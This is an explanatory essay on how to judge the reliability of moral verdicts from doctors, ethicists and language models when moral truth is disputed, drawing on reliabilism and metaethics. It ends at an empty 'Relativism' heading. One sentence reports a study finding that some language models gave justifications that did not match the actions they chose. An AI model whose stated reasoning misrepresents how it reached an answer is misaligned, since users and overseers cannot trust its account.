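# How to assess the reliability of moral judgements when the moral truth is disputed

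## The problem of checking moral verdicts without an agreed answer

A moral verdict is a judgement that a particular act, policy or person is right, wrong, permissible, better or worse. Parents, judges and hospital ethics committees give moral verdicts, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In most fields, we can find out how often someone's judgements are true by comparing them with a ground truth, an agreed set of correct answers. For example, we can compare yesterday's forecast with today's weather, or a radiologist's reading with what the surgeon finds. For many moral questions no such set exists, because the people best placed to compile it disagree about the answers. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have therefore developed indirect tests, such as checking whether a person or model answers the same question the same way twice.

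### A lie at a deathbed

Suppose a woman with a few weeks to live asks her doctor whether she will get better. Her son has begged the doctor to say yes. The doctor thinks a comforting lie is permissible. The hospital's ethicist thinks it is wrong because the woman has a right to know. The son asks whether the lie is permissible and gets the answer from a language model that it may be justifiable as an act of compassion, though much depends on motives and consequences. Which of the three should the hospital consult when a different case comes up?

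In January 2018 the Israeli Medical Association emailed its members a survey that asked whether a physician should tell a patient the truth when the prognosis is very poor. Velan, Ziv and colleagues (2019), in *Truth-telling and doctor-assisted death as perceived by Israeli physicians*, weighted the replies to match the membership and found that 47.4% thought the patient was owed the full truth. Another 45.7% thought a doctor could withhold it if it would do harm, and 6.9% could not choose. Only about one member in ten replied, so the even split may not hold for the whole profession. Among the doctors who answered, 58.9% of those under 35 favoured full disclosure, against 39.3% of those aged 65 or more. If there is a right answer, one of these age groups is closer to it, but the survey cannot show which.

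The Israeli survey asked about withholding the truth, which many people judge less harshly than lying. In *Lay attitudes toward deception in medicine*, many respondents accepted partial disclosure in some cases, but very few would support a doctor who lied outright. So a doctor who gave a permissive answer in the Israeli survey might still refuse the son.

The ethicist could easily have reached the opposite verdict too. Velan and colleagues describe three rival approaches to truth-telling in medicine: one weighs benefits and harms, another treats honesty as a duty or as part of respect for the patient's autonomy, and a third fits the truth to the patient and the culture. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave a similar case to three small, freely available language models. A mother with late-stage dementia, in her last days, asks every morning for her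 husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered one wording of the case much as the son's phone did, but answered another by giving considerations on both sides without choosing between them.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) points out that a biopsy can settle a disagreement between two dermatologists about a mole. No similar test can settle a disagreement between two ethicists or show which of them is the real expert. The paper gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program that learned to advise on medical dilemmas from a professional ethicist's answers. The program needed one definitive answer for each training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it could predict what its own trainer would advise. Harvard Medical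 School's *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* defends the idea that clinical ethicists can be experts, but still treats building feedback mechanisms to assess their proficiency as a central obstacle.

One might let the people who receive the advice judge it. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared advice from the language model GPT-4 with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on twenty dilemmas from his New York Times column, The Ethicist. Raters who did not know the source found the two about equally useful, and in direct comparisons they chose GPT-4's advice as more useful 57% of the time. But people can find advice useful even when its verdict is false. Prose style may also account for part of such preferences, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues about an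 earlier experiment of this type. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that thirteen language models, regardless of size, overwhelmingly wrote in the manner that one psychological theory assigns to the most mature moral reasoners. In some of these models, the stated justification did not match the chosen action.

*MoReBench* (2025) mostly grades the reasoning rather than the conclusion, because a dilemma can have several defensible conclusions. It uses more than 23,000 criteria across 1,000 scenarios, which describe what experts think a good answer should include or avoid. This method catches a judge who misses a relevant detail, such as a dying woman's direct question. However, the criteria are also open to dispute, since the experts' view of which considerations matter is itself partly a moral view.

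### What the dispute is about

Disagreement over whether doctors should lie to terminally ill patients about their condition is partly about facts that a survey can check. *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care* compared what patients wanted with what physicians believed they wanted. It found that 98.1% of patients wanted to be told even if their illness was terminal, while 14.7% of physicians thought that their patients wanted only the family to know, or did not want to know at all. A doctor who defends lying on the ground that patients would rather not hear is mistaken, at least about patients like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* suggests that a good deal of moral disagreement may come from factual disagreement, or from bias and fear. It also describes moral disagreements that remain when people agree on the facts. For example,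 two people may agree that capital punishment deters nobody and still disagree about whether the moral claim that it fits certain crimes is true.

A separate dispute is whether any moral claim is true independently of us. Moral realists hold that some are. *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2021) divides realism into four claims: we should take moral language literally, moral claims express beliefs, at least some of them are true, and their truth depends on neither minds nor language. Relativists tie moral truth to a culture or a point of view. *Disclosure of true medical information* reports that families in Bangladesh commonly ask clinicians to hide a grave prognosis from the patient, and that some interviewees thought this acceptable. A relativist can say that these interviewees are right about Bangladesh, and that a doctor in Boston who finds the practice unacceptable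 is right about Boston. Non-cognitivists think that "lying to the patient is wrong" expresses an attitude and states nothing that could be true or false.

A person's view on one dispute need not determine their view on the other. Someone may be certain that the doctor should not lie and have no opinion about realism, and two convinced realists may disagree about the lie. Both disputes affect what it would mean for the doctor, the ethicist or the model to judge well. A realist wants to know how often their verdicts match the moral facts. A relativist has to ask whose standards apply before checking the verdicts, and a non-cognitivist needs an account of good judgement that doesn't depend on matching moral facts.

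### Two meanings of "reliable"

The obvious word for what the hospital wants is "reliable", which has two established meanings. In the theory of measurement, it means that a procedure gives the same result when someone repeats it. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) use it this way in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, a study of language models that grade other models' answers, and accept the consequence: "A reliable LLM can be consistently wrong". They also note that other researchers use the word for agreement with human raters or for accuracy, and that many don't define it at all. In epistemology, the study of knowledge, reliability is a tendency towards truth. Process reliabilism builds on this meaning, holding that a belief is justified when the process that formed it yields mostly true beliefs. The second meaning is the one that fits the question of who judges well, and the first can simply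 be called "repeatability".

A thermometer that always reads three degrees high gives perfectly repeatable readings, but they are inaccurate, meaning they are not close to the true temperature. In a bath at 20 °C it reads 23 °C every time, so taking more readings there will never reveal the error. Testing it in melting ice will, because the ice is at 0 °C and the thermometer reads 3 °C. Similarly, if comforting lies are wrong, a judge who approves of every such lie gives the same false verdict each time. Revealing that error would take a case whose correct verdict is already agreed, and people disagree about which moral cases could be used this way.

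Validity, by contrast, is the degree to which a test measures what its users mean it to measure. The faulty thermometer has a good deal of validity because its reading rises by five degrees when the bath warms by five, so someone who only wants to know which of two baths is hotter can trust it. A flawless thermometer hung just above a radiator gives exact readings for the air around it, but has little validity as a measure of how warm the room is.

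*Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues) examined 45 collections of test questions and found that many of those built on laypeople's answers treat the answers as moral truth and report a model's "accuracy" against them. ETHICS, one of the most widely reused collections, is presented as representing moral theories such as utilitarianism, but paid online workers in North America and Great Britain wrote most of its parts. A model that scores 90% on such a collection has given the workers' answer nine times in ten. How often the model was right depends on how often the workers were right, which nobody has measured. The paper recommends calling such scores "agreement".

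### How a machine comes to a verdict

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It starts from a prompt, which is the user's text, often together with instructions from the company that runs the service. It then computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could follow. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Any single verdict is therefore one of many that the model could have given to the same prompt.

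Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p raised to the power 1/T. Suppose the son's model must answer in one word, and at temperature 1 it gives "permissible" a probability of 60% and "wrong" 40%. He will then read "wrong" two times in five. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so he will read "permissible" every time and may well mistake a 60% preference for a firm view.

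*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) measures how far a model's verdicts are from a coin flip. If p is the share of runs in which the model picks a given option, its decisiveness is 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over several levels of escalation in the scenario. An even split gives 0 and unanimity gives 1. At one level, the son's model would score 0.04 at temperature 1 and 1 at temperature 0, although the model itself is the same.

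The random draw behind a model's answer can matter a great deal. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had three models pick the best of five answers to non-moral benchmark questions. They repeated this a hundred times at a temperature of 0.25, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the draws. Agreement among the three models was 0.167 in the worst round and complete in the best, with a median of 0.433.

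The wording of the prompt can also make a verdict hard to interpret. Nokhiz and colleagues ended every prompt with the question "Is this morally correct?" In one version of the dementia case, the preceding sentence accused the child of violating a universal duty to tell the truth. In another, it said that telling the truth would put rigid adherence to a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. "This" refers to the lie in the first version and to telling the truth in the second, so a plain yes to both would be a contradiction, and a tester has to read the response carefully to see which act the model endorsed. Many testers avoid this difficulty by telling the model to choose between fixed options. That instruction may matter less than one would expect. When *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) dropped it from a set of clinical cases that each offered two recommendations,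 about 99% of the responses still recommended one of them.

A reward model takes a prompt and a finished answer and returns a single number. Developers usually make one by taking a language model, replacing its last step so that it outputs a score, and training it on comparisons in which people mark which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. The training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. In the most common scheme, a gap of d between two scores corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−d) that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer, so a gap of 0 means even odds and a gap of 1 means about 73%. Only the gaps carry information, so a score of 4.2 means nothing on its own. Developers then use the scores to train another model to write answers that score well. If most raters preferred the answer that permits the lie to the dying woman, the reward model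 will tend to score that answer higher, and the model trained on its scores will tend to permit the lie. The scores are based on the raters' preferences, and whether those preferences follow the moral truth is still in dispute.

### Five tests

Researchers have proposed five main ways to examine a judge whose answers they cannot mark directly.

- **Stability:** the tester asks about the same case again, or about a variant that differs in nothing of moral relevance (the dying woman becomes a dying man), and sees whether the verdict stays the same.
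- **Coherence:** the tester looks at how the judge's beliefs fit together, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does when it asks whether a model that puts one moral principle above a second, and the second above a third, also puts the first above the third.
- **Freedom from known biases:** the tester checks whether verdicts shift with influences that psychologists have already identified as distorting, such as the order of the options or a wish to please the person asking.
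- **Agreement:** the tester gives the same cases to several judges and counts how often their verdicts coincide.
- **Settled cases:** the tester uses questions whose answer people treat as known, such as Peter Singer's example of whether to ruin a new suit to pull a drowning toddler out of a shallow pond, and counts how many the judge gets right.

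## Reliability as the share of true verdicts a process yields

If the hospital had a list of right answers, it could work out what share of the verdicts given by the doctor, the ethicist and the model was true for each of them. This share is called the truth ratio, and it runs from 0 (all false) to 1 (all true).

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) based process reliabilism on the share of true beliefs a process yields. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation mostly produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. Goldman proposed that this difference explains why we call the latter beliefs justified, and why justification comes in degrees. Someone who has a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it far away, because people make fewer mistakes at close range.

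A reliable process can yield some false beliefs, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) suggests only that it must be well above 0.5. Goldman also left open whether to count the beliefs a process actually produces or those it would produce in realistic circumstances. The choice matters for an ethicist who rules on only three cases in her life and gets each right by luck, because her actual share is 1 even if she would have been wrong about most others.

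Many verdicts rest on other beliefs. The doctor may think he can lie because the truth would distress the woman and sparing her distress matters more than honesty. Goldman calls a process belief-dependent if it takes beliefs as inputs, and belief-independent if it doesn't. Even excellent reasoning can reach false conclusions from false premises, so he requires only that a belief-dependent process be conditionally reliable, that is, that its outputs be mostly true when its inputs are true. The doctor's verdict is then justified if his reasoning is conditionally reliable and the beliefs he reasoned from are themselves justified. Those beliefs may rest on others, but the chain has to start with a reliable belief-independent process. The chain behind the belief about distress can start with what the doctor sees and hears at the bedside. For the belief that sparing distress matters more than honesty,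 the usual candidate is moral intuition, whose reliability is in dispute.

Small errors also accumulate over a series of steps, as Goldman concedes in a note. If each of seven steps is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and mistakes never cancel out, the conclusion is right only 48% of the time.

A belief can lose its justification too. In Goldman's example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at that age and later developed pseudo-memories. He has excellent reason to trust them but keeps believing the memories. Goldman thinks that Jones is no longer justified, although memory is a reliable process, because proper use of the evidence he had would have made him give the beliefs up. Philosophers call such evidence a defeater. Several attacks on moral intuition offer defeaters. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions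 Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton 2014) examines Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's attack, which starts from framing effects. Shafer-Landau discusses others that start from evolution in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*. As the Jones case shows, a defeater can remove justification even when it is misleading. A doctor with a high truth ratio could lose his justification because of a bad argument that he had good reason to trust.

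### Being reliable without being able to show it

Russ Shafer-Landau's book *Moral Realism* (2003) applies reliabilism to ethics. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks some moral principles are self-evident, such as that it is wrong, other things being equal, to sell another person's secrets purely for personal gain. But such principles don't entail verdicts about particular cases. A principle against lying could be self-evident in this way and still leave open whether the doctor may lie to this woman. Shafer-Landau thinks people can know the answer without inferring it from anything else, provided they reach it by a generally reliable method of moral thought.

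On this view, people can be justified in a moral judgement without knowing that their method is reliable. Suppose the doctor's way of weighing honesty against distress gives true verdicts nine times in ten and the ethicist's six times in ten. The doctor may then be justified and the ethicist not, even if both feel equally sure and nobody at the hospital can tell whose method is better. Goldman accepts this consequence for beliefs in general. He thinks that someone who learned a fact from compelling evidence is still justified in believing it after forgetting the evidence, even though they may be unable to defend the belief.

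Laurence BonJour's example of Norman challenges this view. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, or that anyone could. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks it obvious that Norman isn't justified, whatever his truth ratio. One reply is that people classify Norman's power with telepathy and other processes they already think unreliable. Another, from the philosopher Jack Lyons, is that a belief like Norman's is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight did. Moral intuition may well meet that condition, so a reliabilist can reject Norman's belief without rejecting the doctor's.

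The reviewer of *Moral Realism* suspects that morality is more like table manners than like distant stars. There could be facts about the stars that nobody will ever be able to know, but it makes very little sense to say that one way of arranging knives and forks is correct even though nobody could ever know it. This is an objection to Shafer-Landau's realism, so a reliabilist who rejects realism can accept it.

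Even if Shafer-Landau is right, a high truth ratio that nobody can detect doesn't help the hospital choose whom to consult next time.

### Which process produced the verdict?

Only a type of process can have a truth ratio, because a single event happens just once. But every event belongs to many types. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. She has used her eyes, judged a tree by the shape of its leaves, and classified a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window. People are usually right when they use their eyes, but usually wrong when they classify trees behind solid obstructions. Reliabilists therefore have to say which type determines whether Smith's belief is justified, and this is the generality problem.

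Suppose that someone who knows the moral truth has marked every verdict the ethicist ever gave as true or false, including her verdict that the doctor must not lie.

| Type of process | Verdicts | True | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her moral verdicts | 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 |
| Her verdicts on medical cases | 300 | 255 | 0.85 |
| Her verdicts on end-of-life cases | 60 | 33 | 0.55 |
| Her verdicts on end-of-life cases after talking to the patient | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |
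| Her verdict on this case | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

If justification requires a ratio of at least 0.75, her verdict about the lie is justified when classed as a medical verdict, but not when classed as a moral or end-of-life verdict. It is also justified if she talked to the woman first and we count only verdicts reached after such a conversation. The narrowest description covers only this one verdict, so the ratio is 1 if the verdict is true, and a lucky guess would count as perfectly reliable.

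With a language model, it is unclear even what counts as the process. (Whether a model believes anything is a separate question, but if its verdicts are true or false, they have a truth ratio.) The truth ratio of the son's model depends on the temperature even when the prompt and the weights stay the same, so identifying the process with the weights, the numbers that training fixes and that turn a prompt into probabilities for the next token, does not settle the ratio. If the lie is wrong, the model gives the true verdict in 40% of runs at temperature 1, 31% at 0.5 and none at 0. If the lie is permissible, the figures are 60%, 69% and 100%.

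A model's share of true verdicts depends on whether the process is defined as its weights alone or as its weights plus a kind of prompt. Suppose the model is right about end-of-life cases 80% of the time when a nurse describes them neutrally, and 50% of the time when the person asking makes clear which answer they want. If nine prompts in ten are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, the model is right 77% of the time overall. That figure is close to the 80% a nurse can expect, but far above the 50% a son can expect if he makes clear he wants to hear yes.

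The deployed system includes still more, such as the company's standing instructions, the temperature setting and any documents the software looks up before answering. Goldman faced a similar question about whether events outside a person's body are part of the process that forms a belief. He decided, with some hesitation, to count only what happens in the nervous system, because justification seems to depend on how well a person handles the information that reaches them. The hospital would be taking advice from the whole system, so it needs the whole system's ratio, even though an analogy with Goldman's view might leave out the documents and the instructions. It would also need a fresh estimate after each update. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related difficulty raised by Matthew Frise. Weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, so a reliabilist has to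 say which period counts.

### Replies to the generality problem

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. The rule for choosing types must be general, since picking a type case by case to get the desired answer explains nothing. The share of true beliefs that each chosen type produces must roughly match how justified those beliefs seem. And the rule must not bring in another theory of justification under a different name, as it would if the only two types were "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". They think no proposal meets all three.

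One family of proposals relies on the categories people ordinarily use. Most people would say that Smith formed her belief by seeing the tree, and would not mention the afternoon. When the philosopher Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions, they largely agreed on which verb described how each character had reached theirs. Their reliability estimates for the characters' processes also correlated with their views on whether the beliefs were justified. Conee and Feldman object that everyday categories are too broad. A quick glance justifies the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has. These proposals help little with language models, because "the chatbot worked it out" covers every verdict that any chatbot gives.

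Very narrow process types have the opposite fault. Suppose we group together only beliefs that share all their psychological causes, and therefore their content. Then any belief in a necessary truth, one that could not have been false, comes from a perfectly reliable process, however foolishly the believer arrived at it. This is a serious problem for ethics because many realists regard basic moral principles as necessary truths. Someone who accepted a true principle by tossing a coin would count as perfectly reliable about it.

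Lyons looks to cognitive science for a middle way. He identifies a process by the procedure the mind follows and by the values of its parameters, the variables that affect the procedure in a lawlike way. For eyesight, these include the brightness of the light. Temperature would be an obvious parameter for a language model, and how strongly the prompt hints at a preferred answer might be another.

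Michael Bishop replies that the problem arises for every plausible theory of justification, not only reliabilism, because anyone who defends a belief by saying that they reasoned reliably has to say which way of reasoning they mean. Goldman adds, in later work, that we often recognise reliability without being able to describe the process in detail. For example, Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots and can conclude that her technique is reliable, though he could not say exactly what it is. This seems right about basketball, where Henry can see whether the ball goes in, but the hospital has no comparable way to see whether a verdict is true.

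### Truth-ratio induction

Sinhababu, in *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, proposes to get around this by counting true beliefs where we can check them. On this account, the best way to sort processes into types is the one that best predicts which beliefs will be true. If one process produces both moral and non-moral beliefs, we can measere its truth ratio on the non-moral ones and expect about the same ratio on the moral ones. Sinhababu calls this truth-ratio induction.

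The method assumes that a change of subject matter does not by itself affect how reliable a process is. Sinhababu defends this with the case of Ed, who has paid to have his head frozen after death because he hopes a future society will revive him. Ed admits that wishful thinking has misled him about sport, investing and love, but says it has never been wrong about freezing his head. We rightly ignore this defence. Similarly, Galileo's critics could have said that a telescope's success with ships on the horizon was no evidence that it would work on Jupiter. Ole Rømer trusted telescopes anyway, and in 1676 he used an eclipse of one of Jupiter's moons to estimate the speed of light to within 30%.

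The application to ethics is less secure. People are bad at telling very large numbers apart, and often place a million halfway between a thousand and a billion on a number line. Sinhababu links this to a survey that asked three groups what they would pay to save seabirds from an oil spill. The median offers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If the same weakness with numbers explains both results, we have a reason to distrust moral judgements about harm on a very large scale, without assuming anything about what birds are worth. However, the offers also depend on what people can afford, so they don't measure moral beliefs alone.

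Sinhababu's other main example is introspection, which is generally reliable about what our experiences are like, such as how loud a sound seems. Some philosophers think introspection also tells us that pleasure is good. If it does, that belief is reliably formed too, and if every other source of basic moral beliefs turns out to be unreliable, the result is hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Sinhababu offers this as a hypothesis for psychologists to investigate. A critic can accept that introspection reveals how pleasure feels but deny that it reveals that pleasure is good, in which case introspection's reliability doesn't support any moral belief.

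The argument depends on whether the same process produces both kinds of belief. Sinhababu admits that we could be wrong about this without noticing, and mentions a theory on which the ability that lets us detect other people also leads us to believe in gods. With a language model, there is a specific reason to doubt that the process is the same, because developers can train its answers to medical exam questions against an answer key, whereas preference training on moral questions follows what raters like. A high exam score is good evidence about the model's moral verdicts only if they depend on the same process as its exam answers.

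Sinhababu's second method uses contradictions. If a process leads people to opposite verdicts on the same question, at least one verdict is false, and we can count that error without knowing which one is wrong.

Even when a process's truth ratio is known, the probability that a particular verdict is true can differ from it. Sinhababu imagines drawing a marble in dim light from an urn that holds 99 red marbles and one green one. If our colour vision is right 90% of the time for either colour, a marble that looks green has only about an 8% chance of being green, because far more red marbles than green ones will look green. In the same way, if an ethicist with a truth ratio of 0.9 concludes that torture for fun is permissible, she is very probably mistaken.

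### Marking one's own answers

A judge might try to establish its own reliability by checking its verdicts one at a time. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated the problem with the case of Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's petrol gauge shows, although she has no prior reason to trust it. When the gauge reads "full", she believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, a procedure philosophers call bootstrapping. If the gauge is accurate, every step she takes is reliable, so simple reliabilism seems to imply that her conclusion is justified, even though she has never checked the tank in any other way.

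An ethicist who reviews her old verdicts by asking herself whether they were right is in much the same position, as is a developer who has a model mark its own moral answers. Suppose the son's model marks its verdict on the lie by answering the question again with the same probabilities and checking whether the two answers match. They match every time at temperature 0 and in 52% of runs at temperature 1 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), whether the lie was right or wrong.

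One diagnosis is that Roxanne's investigation was "no-lose", meaning it could never have counted against the gauge. The model's self-check at temperature 0 is also a no-lose investigation. At temperature 1, the check can reveal that a model contradicts itself, but a model that gave the same false verdict every time would still pass.

However, requiring proof that a source is reliable before we use it would be too strict. William Alston, who gave epistemic circularity its name, argued that we cannot show sense perception to be reliable without relying on it at some point. An eye test, for example, depends on someone seeing the chart. Stewart Cohen pointed out that bootstrapping is a problem for any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before we have reason to think it reliable. James van Cleve argues that theories which rule out such justification lead to widespread scepticism. If we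 may trust our eyes without first proving them reliable, it seems unfair to require that proof for moral intuition.

Eyesight and intuition can both fail a check. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight, and a person may find that two of their moral verdicts conflict. But sight and touch detect the stick in different ways, so they are unlikely to share a mistake. An ethicist who reconsiders her verdict uses much the same intuitions as before, and colleagues who trained with her may share them. We also know how light carries information from objects to the eye, so we can explain why eyes fail in the dark and predict when not to trust them. Shafer-Landau can't give a similar account of intuition, because on his view moral facts have no causal powers of their own. The reviewer of his book doubts that perception is a good model for morality as Shafer-Landau understands it. Eklund and Michaelson,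 responding to a later theory he developed with John Bengson and Terence Cuneo, likewise think that comparing our practices of moral intuition and perception raises difficult questions for everyone.

The comparison works better for realists who regard moral properties as part of the natural world. David Brink argues that the injustice of apartheid helps explain the protests and instability it produced. If he is right, observation can bear on moral claims roughly as it does on claims in social science. A critic will answer that the protesters' belief that apartheid was unjust explains the protests just as well, and that they would have held this belief whether or not it was true.

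## What would count as a moral error

Whether observation can be evidence for or against a moral claim depends on what would make the claim true. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Its main theories differ on what a false verdict is, and therefore on what a truth ratio measures.

Philosophers also disagree about whether coherence and stability are evidence that a moral judgement is true or are what makes it true. A pregnancy test gives evidence of something that is already the case, so it can be wrong. A raffle draw makes a ticket the winner or, as philosophers put it, constitutes the result. The organiser can still make a mistake, such as leaving half the tickets out of the drum, but a draw that follows the rules can't pick the wrong ticket. A perfectly coherent judge may therefore be wrong about everything if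 coherence is only evidence of truth, but not if it constitutes truth.

### A coherent Caligula

Ancient historians describe the Roman emperor Caligula as delighting in cruelty. Philosophers use an imaginary version of him as a test case, and *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* cites a 1999 article by Allan Gibbard for it. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the relevant facts, including how much torture hurts, and none of his values conflict. He would always say that he ought to torture a prisoner for fun, however the question was worded. His judgements would therefore be both fully stable and fully coherent.

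Most people are sure that he is wrong. Metaethical theories differ about whether he is, and about what his mistake would consist in.

### Realism

Machuca's *Moral Skepticism* distinguishes two kinds of realist, both of whom believe in mind-independent moral facts. Robust realists think these facts are irreducibly moral and have no causal powers. Naturalist realists think they are identical or reducible to natural facts.

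For a robust realist, a verdict is false when it doesn't match the moral facts. If cruelty is wrong, all of Caligula's verdicts in favour of torture are false, and because he is consistent, he never reaches a true one by accident. Coherence can be a sign of truth when a judge's beliefs were mostly sound to begin with, though results in probability theory limit even that inference. But Caligula began with a love of cruelty, so making his other beliefs fit it made more of them false.

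Robust realism gives reliability its most straightforward meaning but offers little help in measuring it. David Enoch, who defends robust realism, holds that it could be true even if nobody's moral beliefs were justified. Machuca doubts that anyone could comfortably accept both robust realism and the claim that no moral beliefs are justified. A person who thinks we can't know whether torture is wrong needs to explain how we could know that there are moral facts at all.

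Christine Korsgaard raises a different complaint in *The Sources of Normativity*. Even if it is a fact that Caligula ought not to torture the prisoner, why should he comply? She observes that this sort of question becomes urgent when doing what is right is hard. A robust realist can answer that the fact is itself a conclusive reason, but someone who doubts that such reasons exist will want an argument for that.

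If naturalists are right, ordinary investigation can expose some moral errors. Suppose what Caligula ought to do is simply whatever produces the most welfare. Then an investigator could show his verdict is false by comparing the prisoner's agony with Caligula's amusement. Coherence would again be only a sign of truth, as it is for beliefs about bridges.

The harder task is to say which natural property "ought" refers to. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, imagines two communities whose words for "ought" refer to slightly different properties. In some situation, killing one person to save five has the first community's property, and letting the five die has the second's. Even if everyone knows everything about both properties, the communities still disagree about what to do. Caligula could likewise use "ought" for whatever causes the most suffering. All his verdicts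 would then be true in his language, but that would not help the prisoner. So the hospital would need to know that an adviser's verdicts are true in the sense of "ought" that should guide its decisions.

### Constructivism

Constructivists think moral questions have answers, but that the answers depend on the standpoint of the people who have to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes how Korsgaard contrasts this view with realism. Realists think some procedures for answering moral questions are correct because they track facts that exist independently of those procedures. Korsgaard thinks moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them, which makes moral reasoning more like the raffle draw.

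Sharon Street applies this idea to all reasons for action. On her definition, quoted in Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a fact gives someone a reason to act if the judgement that it does so withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons. On this view, people can be mistaken about their reasons. In one of Street's examples, a woman judges that she must get to Rome immediately but doesn't realise that she can only do so by plane. She still has a reason to take the plane, because her own judgement commits her to the necessary means.

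In another example, someone judges that she ought to eat a bowl of chili and that she ought to live a long and healthy life, but the chili contains nuts and she is allergic to them. Her judgement about health prevails because it supports, and is supported by, far more of what she values. The doctor at the deathbed could likewise be wrong by his own standards if he thinks it is permissible to lie to the dying woman but has spent his career insisting that patients make their own decisions.

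Caligula makes no such mistake, because his verdict fits everything else he values. Street therefore accepts that he has conclusive reason to torture. For her, coherence with his other judgements is part of what makes the verdict correct. But most of us have conclusive reason to stop him, because our reasons depend on our own values. Guardo calls this kind of constructivism Humean, after David Hume. On this view, people have similar reasons only because they happen to share a human nature and start from similar values. Street prefers it to realism partly because of an argument about how evolution shaped those values.

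Street has also defended a stranger coherent character, invented by Derek Parfit, who cares about pain in the usual way except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Street suggests that he looks less irrational when we imagine him in detail, since he might go through Tuesday's pain as calmly as a Buddhist monk on hot coals. Richard Chappell objects, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), that a man this calm isn't really suffering. Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday, when a machine will make him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday's suffering after all. If he picks Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as he first seemed, however coherent his preferences are. Street could reject this last step, which relies on intuition, but many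 people who would hesitate to call Caligula irrational will share that intuition.

Judges who contradict themselves raise a further difficulty. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a diner who judges that she ought to choose the soup over the salad and also the salad over the soup, knowing she can't have both. For Street, two judgements in such open conflict aren't genuine judgements, so they create no reasons. The diner then seems to have no reason to choose either dish, although both are nutritious and cheap. If her two verdicts aren't genuine judgements, anyone counting errors might have to leave both out instead of counting one as false.

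Street extends her view to reasons for belief. Guardo imagines Shannon, who thinks that people should usually accept what their other beliefs make very likely, but not if doing so would make them severely depressed. If this exception fits the rest of her standards, she may have no reason to accept a depressing conclusion, even one that follows from her other beliefs. Guardo uses this example to challenge Street's claim that everyone, whatever they value, has conclusive reason to be a constructivist. Shannon could also dismiss strong evidence that her own moral verdicts are usually wrong.

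Korsgaard denies that a perfectly coherent Caligula is possible. On her Kantian version of constructivism, we treat our ends as worth pursuing because we have rationally chosen them. So anyone who values anything must value their own capacity for rational choice, which she calls humanity. The prisoner has this capacity too, so Caligula is incoherent if he values it in himself but disregards it in the prisoner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the argument to a Mafioso, who fails as a rational agent because no universal principle could justify his conduct.

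If the argument works, a perfectly coherent judge would condemn cruelty, and the only doubt about a judge who scored well on a coherence test would be whether the test was deep enough. But the argument depends on the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's. Caligula can say that he values his capacity to choose because it is his, and a Humean sees no contradiction in that.

Some constructivists take a position between Street's and Korsgaard's. According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, David Velleman thinks that every agent aims at self-understanding and that this shared aim gives all agents a core of common moral themes, while other moral facts vary with the agent's perspective. A judge could then be wrong by everyone's standards about the core, but only by some people's standards about other moral questions.

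### Relativism

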